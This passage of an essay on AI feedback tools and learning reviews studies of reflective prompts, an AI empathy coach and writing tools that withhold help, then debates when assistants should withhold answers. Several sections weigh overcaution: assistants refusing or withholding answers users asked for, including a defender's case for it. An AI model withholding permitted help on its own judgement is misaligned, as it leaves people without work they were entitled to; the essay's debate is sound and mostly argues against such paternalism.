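Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some students considered the reflective prompts and sensibly decided to leave their work alone. This is possible, but half the drafts in this group went from feedback to submission in about a minute or less, which leaves little time for reading and reflection. The final work was equally good in all three groups, at 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, so the extra revisions didn't visibly improve it. The experiment shows that students can fail to respond to reflective prompts. It doesn't show that the prompts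 teach less, because nobody tested what the students could do without feedback.

Optional help can fail in the same way. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), a later and larger study of feedback workflows, found that students who had to seek out AI assistance did so for only 1 per cent of their drafts. A workflow that showed students suggestions and let them choose which to use produced about 0.6 more revisions per draft.

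Feedback had a much clearer effect on skill in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026). The 968 participants, all American adults, each had three four-minute text conversations in which they tried to comfort a language model playing a person in trouble, such as someone who had just lost a job. Between conversations, some got written feedback from an AI coach, some watched short videos of a human coach, some got both, and a control group got neither.

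People scored higher on the researchers' measure for inviting the other person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding, and lower for giving unwanted advice, talking about themselves and dismissing feelings. The AI coach raised scores in the later conversations by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55 and the combination by 1.26.

Participants wrote these later messages themselves, so the messages measure unaided ability, though only within a single session. Only 1.3 per cent of the next conversations contained a complete phrase that the coach had recommended, although about a quarter contained three-word fragments such as "tell me more".

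A language model did the scoring, using the same six behaviours that the coach had taught, so the scores probably overstate the benefit of coaching. Human judges broadly agreed with them, though. Kumar and colleagues calculate that an observer would prefer the conversation after coaching about two times in three. The coach may not have needed to be an AI, since about a minute and a half of video produced more than half the gain. No group had a model write the replies for them, so the experiment can't show whether people learned more from feedback than they would have from ready-made examples.

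In both studies, people made an attempt before they got any comments. The reflective prompts left students to work out what was wrong, whereas the coach told people what was wrong and explained what to do instead. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that people learn more when an assistant tells them less.

### Programs that won't write for the user

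Some developers have designed writing software to limit the help it gives. *Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes a program that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and never writes any of the student's essay. The student submits a draft and picks one of two critics. "Reviewer #2" asks four questions, about the main claim, the reasoning, opposing views and the argument's scope. "Confused Reader" asks two questions about passages an outsider might not follow.

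The student must then write a defence before she can see any suggestions. The software checks that the defence has at least 18 words, includes a word such as "because", and shares some vocabulary with the question. If it fails, she gets advice on improving it. After two failed attempts, the software accepts any genuine attempt of at least ten words. The language model then runs its own check and can still withhold the suggestions.

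Bi and colleagues write that effort "provably precedes support", which is too strong, since a student could pass the first check by writing "because" and repeating words from the question. The new gate is still harder to cheat than the one in an earlier version, which released its suggestions after a single typed character. The program is a prototype that its developers have equipped for classroom studies.

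Other interfaces still offer help but try to make users notice when they rely on it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story, with AI suggestions for some tasks. People who saw a complete answer wrote text that resembled it more closely. The researchers then built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the AI's. Four students tried it while thinking aloud, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing.

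In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a writing assistant with 401 people who wrote about things they were grateful for. One version asked a reflective question after 20 seconds of inactivity, and the other offered to continue the sentence after about one second. People found the sentence completions more usable, and their mood improved more with them. The questions better preserved people's sense that the writing was their own, but some people didn't notice them. If users generally prefer sentence completions, companies have a commercial reason to offer them.

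Students made encouraging comments about two classroom tools. *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026) reports interviews with students who had used an AI feedback tool for a week. One said that earlier feedback helped them anticipate what to fix before the tool prompted them, but a week is too short to show a lasting habit. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, 2025) describes a system that made biology students explain their answers and rate their confidence before they got feedback. Students said they did the same in their real exams.

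None of these studies of writing tools tested whether people wrote better alone afterwards. Ahmad's evidence that the habit carried over relies on students' own reports. For now, the studies of the empathy coach and the hint-giving tutor in Turkey give better evidence of what people can do after they stop using such a system, though only the coach produced a gain.

### Study modes

The main assistants now have settings for learners. Anthropic announced Claude for Education in April 2025, and OpenAI announced a study mode for ChatGPT that July. Both are meant to guide the user through a problem instead of just solving it. Fan looked for evaluations of any such mode and found none up to mid-2026 that measured learning.

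Experiments on similar tools can't fill this gap. Teachers helped prepare the Turkish tutor for particular problems, whereas a general study mode has to handle whatever the student brings. She can also switch to an ordinary chat when the study mode's questions annoy her. Students who ignored optional help on 99 per cent of their drafts may be reluctant to turn on an option that slows their homework.

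A useful trial would therefore count everyone who was offered the mode, including those who switched it off. Otherwise the results would mostly reflect the keenest students, who would probably keep it on.

### What developers say about reliance

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It says Claude should consider the goals behind a request and the user's "long-term flourishing", but also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and avoid paternalism. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve.

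OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the equivalent document for OpenAI's models. It discourages them from fostering emotional reliance, which is a different problem from losing practice at a skill such as algebra. Much of the rest consists of defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI adds in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

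Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's judgement than OpenAI's does. If a student has mentioned that she is revising for an exam, Claude should take that into account even if she now asks only for the answer. OpenAI's defaults make it easier to know who is in charge, but a user who never changes them gets whatever the company chose. Both companies let a business or school build a tutor that gives only hints.

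These documents describe what the companies intend. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude may not always behave as their document describes. Researchers could check a model's behavior by sending it the same request many times, sometimes adding that the user wants to learn, and seeing whether that changes the reply.

### When the user only wants the answer

A plumber who asks for a polite payment reminder to send a customer may have no interest in learning to write one. Asking him what tone would work best wastes his time and treats him like a pupil. Someone with aphasia could be unable to do the task at all if the assistant insists that they try first. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", and they consider an unhelpful answer a real drawback, though sometimes an acceptable one.

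A defender of withholding help could reply that answering at once also steers people. Users rarely notice at the time that they are missing a chance to learn. A student who wants a solution at midnight may wish during the exam that she had worked it out herself. If the right test is what she would endorse on reflection, giving her the solution might be the wrong choice.

Developers often don't know which kind of help teaches. Reflective prompts led to few revisions in Alsaiari's course, while finished examples taught people to write better cover letters. When an assistant withholds an answer, the user goes without it and may not learn anything as a result, so there is a good case for giving adults the answer and offering to explain it.

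A school can reasonably choose an AI tutor that gives only hints, because it sets exercises for practice and copying the answers defeats that purpose. But it can't stop pupils from using another chatbot at home.

### How an assistant could tell

An assistant can't tell from a fractions problem alone whether it comes from a pupil or from a cook adjusting a recipe. Knowing the user's job doesn't show whether they need to learn the method or only need the answer, since experts are still beginners at some things.

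An assistant that guessed from the conversation whether a user was doing coursework would often withhold help by mistake. Suppose that 100 out of 800 conversations are coursework, in line with Fan's figure of one in eight, and that the assistant correctly recognises 90 per cent of these but mistakes 10 per cent of the others for coursework. It would then hold back in 160 conversations, of which 70, or 44 per cent, would not be coursework. In some of the other 90, the student would only be checking an answer they had already worked out.

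Anthropic treats reliance as a matter of degree in its research on how conversations with Claude can undermine people's judgement. Asking "should I send this now?" is different from delegating every decision. An assistant can detect that difference only if it remembers many conversations, which some users won't want. Even then, it can't see what users do without it, and a woman who has Claude write all her work emails may also write a diary by hand every night.

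Users may not know how much they delegate. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) presents a short questionnaire on how often people let a model do their reasoning, creating, learning and communicating. The questionnaire runs entirely in the browser and stores nothing. There is no evidence yet that its scores are reliable or valid.

The simplest way for an assistant to find out how much help a user wants is to ask, but asking before every answer would soon become tiresome. The user could instead set a rule in advance. For example, a student might tell her assistant at the start of term to withhold full solutions in statistics until she has tried the problem, and to answer everything else at once. She could also ask for any change to this setting to take a day, so that she couldn't cancel it the night before a deadline. The assistant would then sometimes refuse her requests, but it would be following a rule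 she had chosen.
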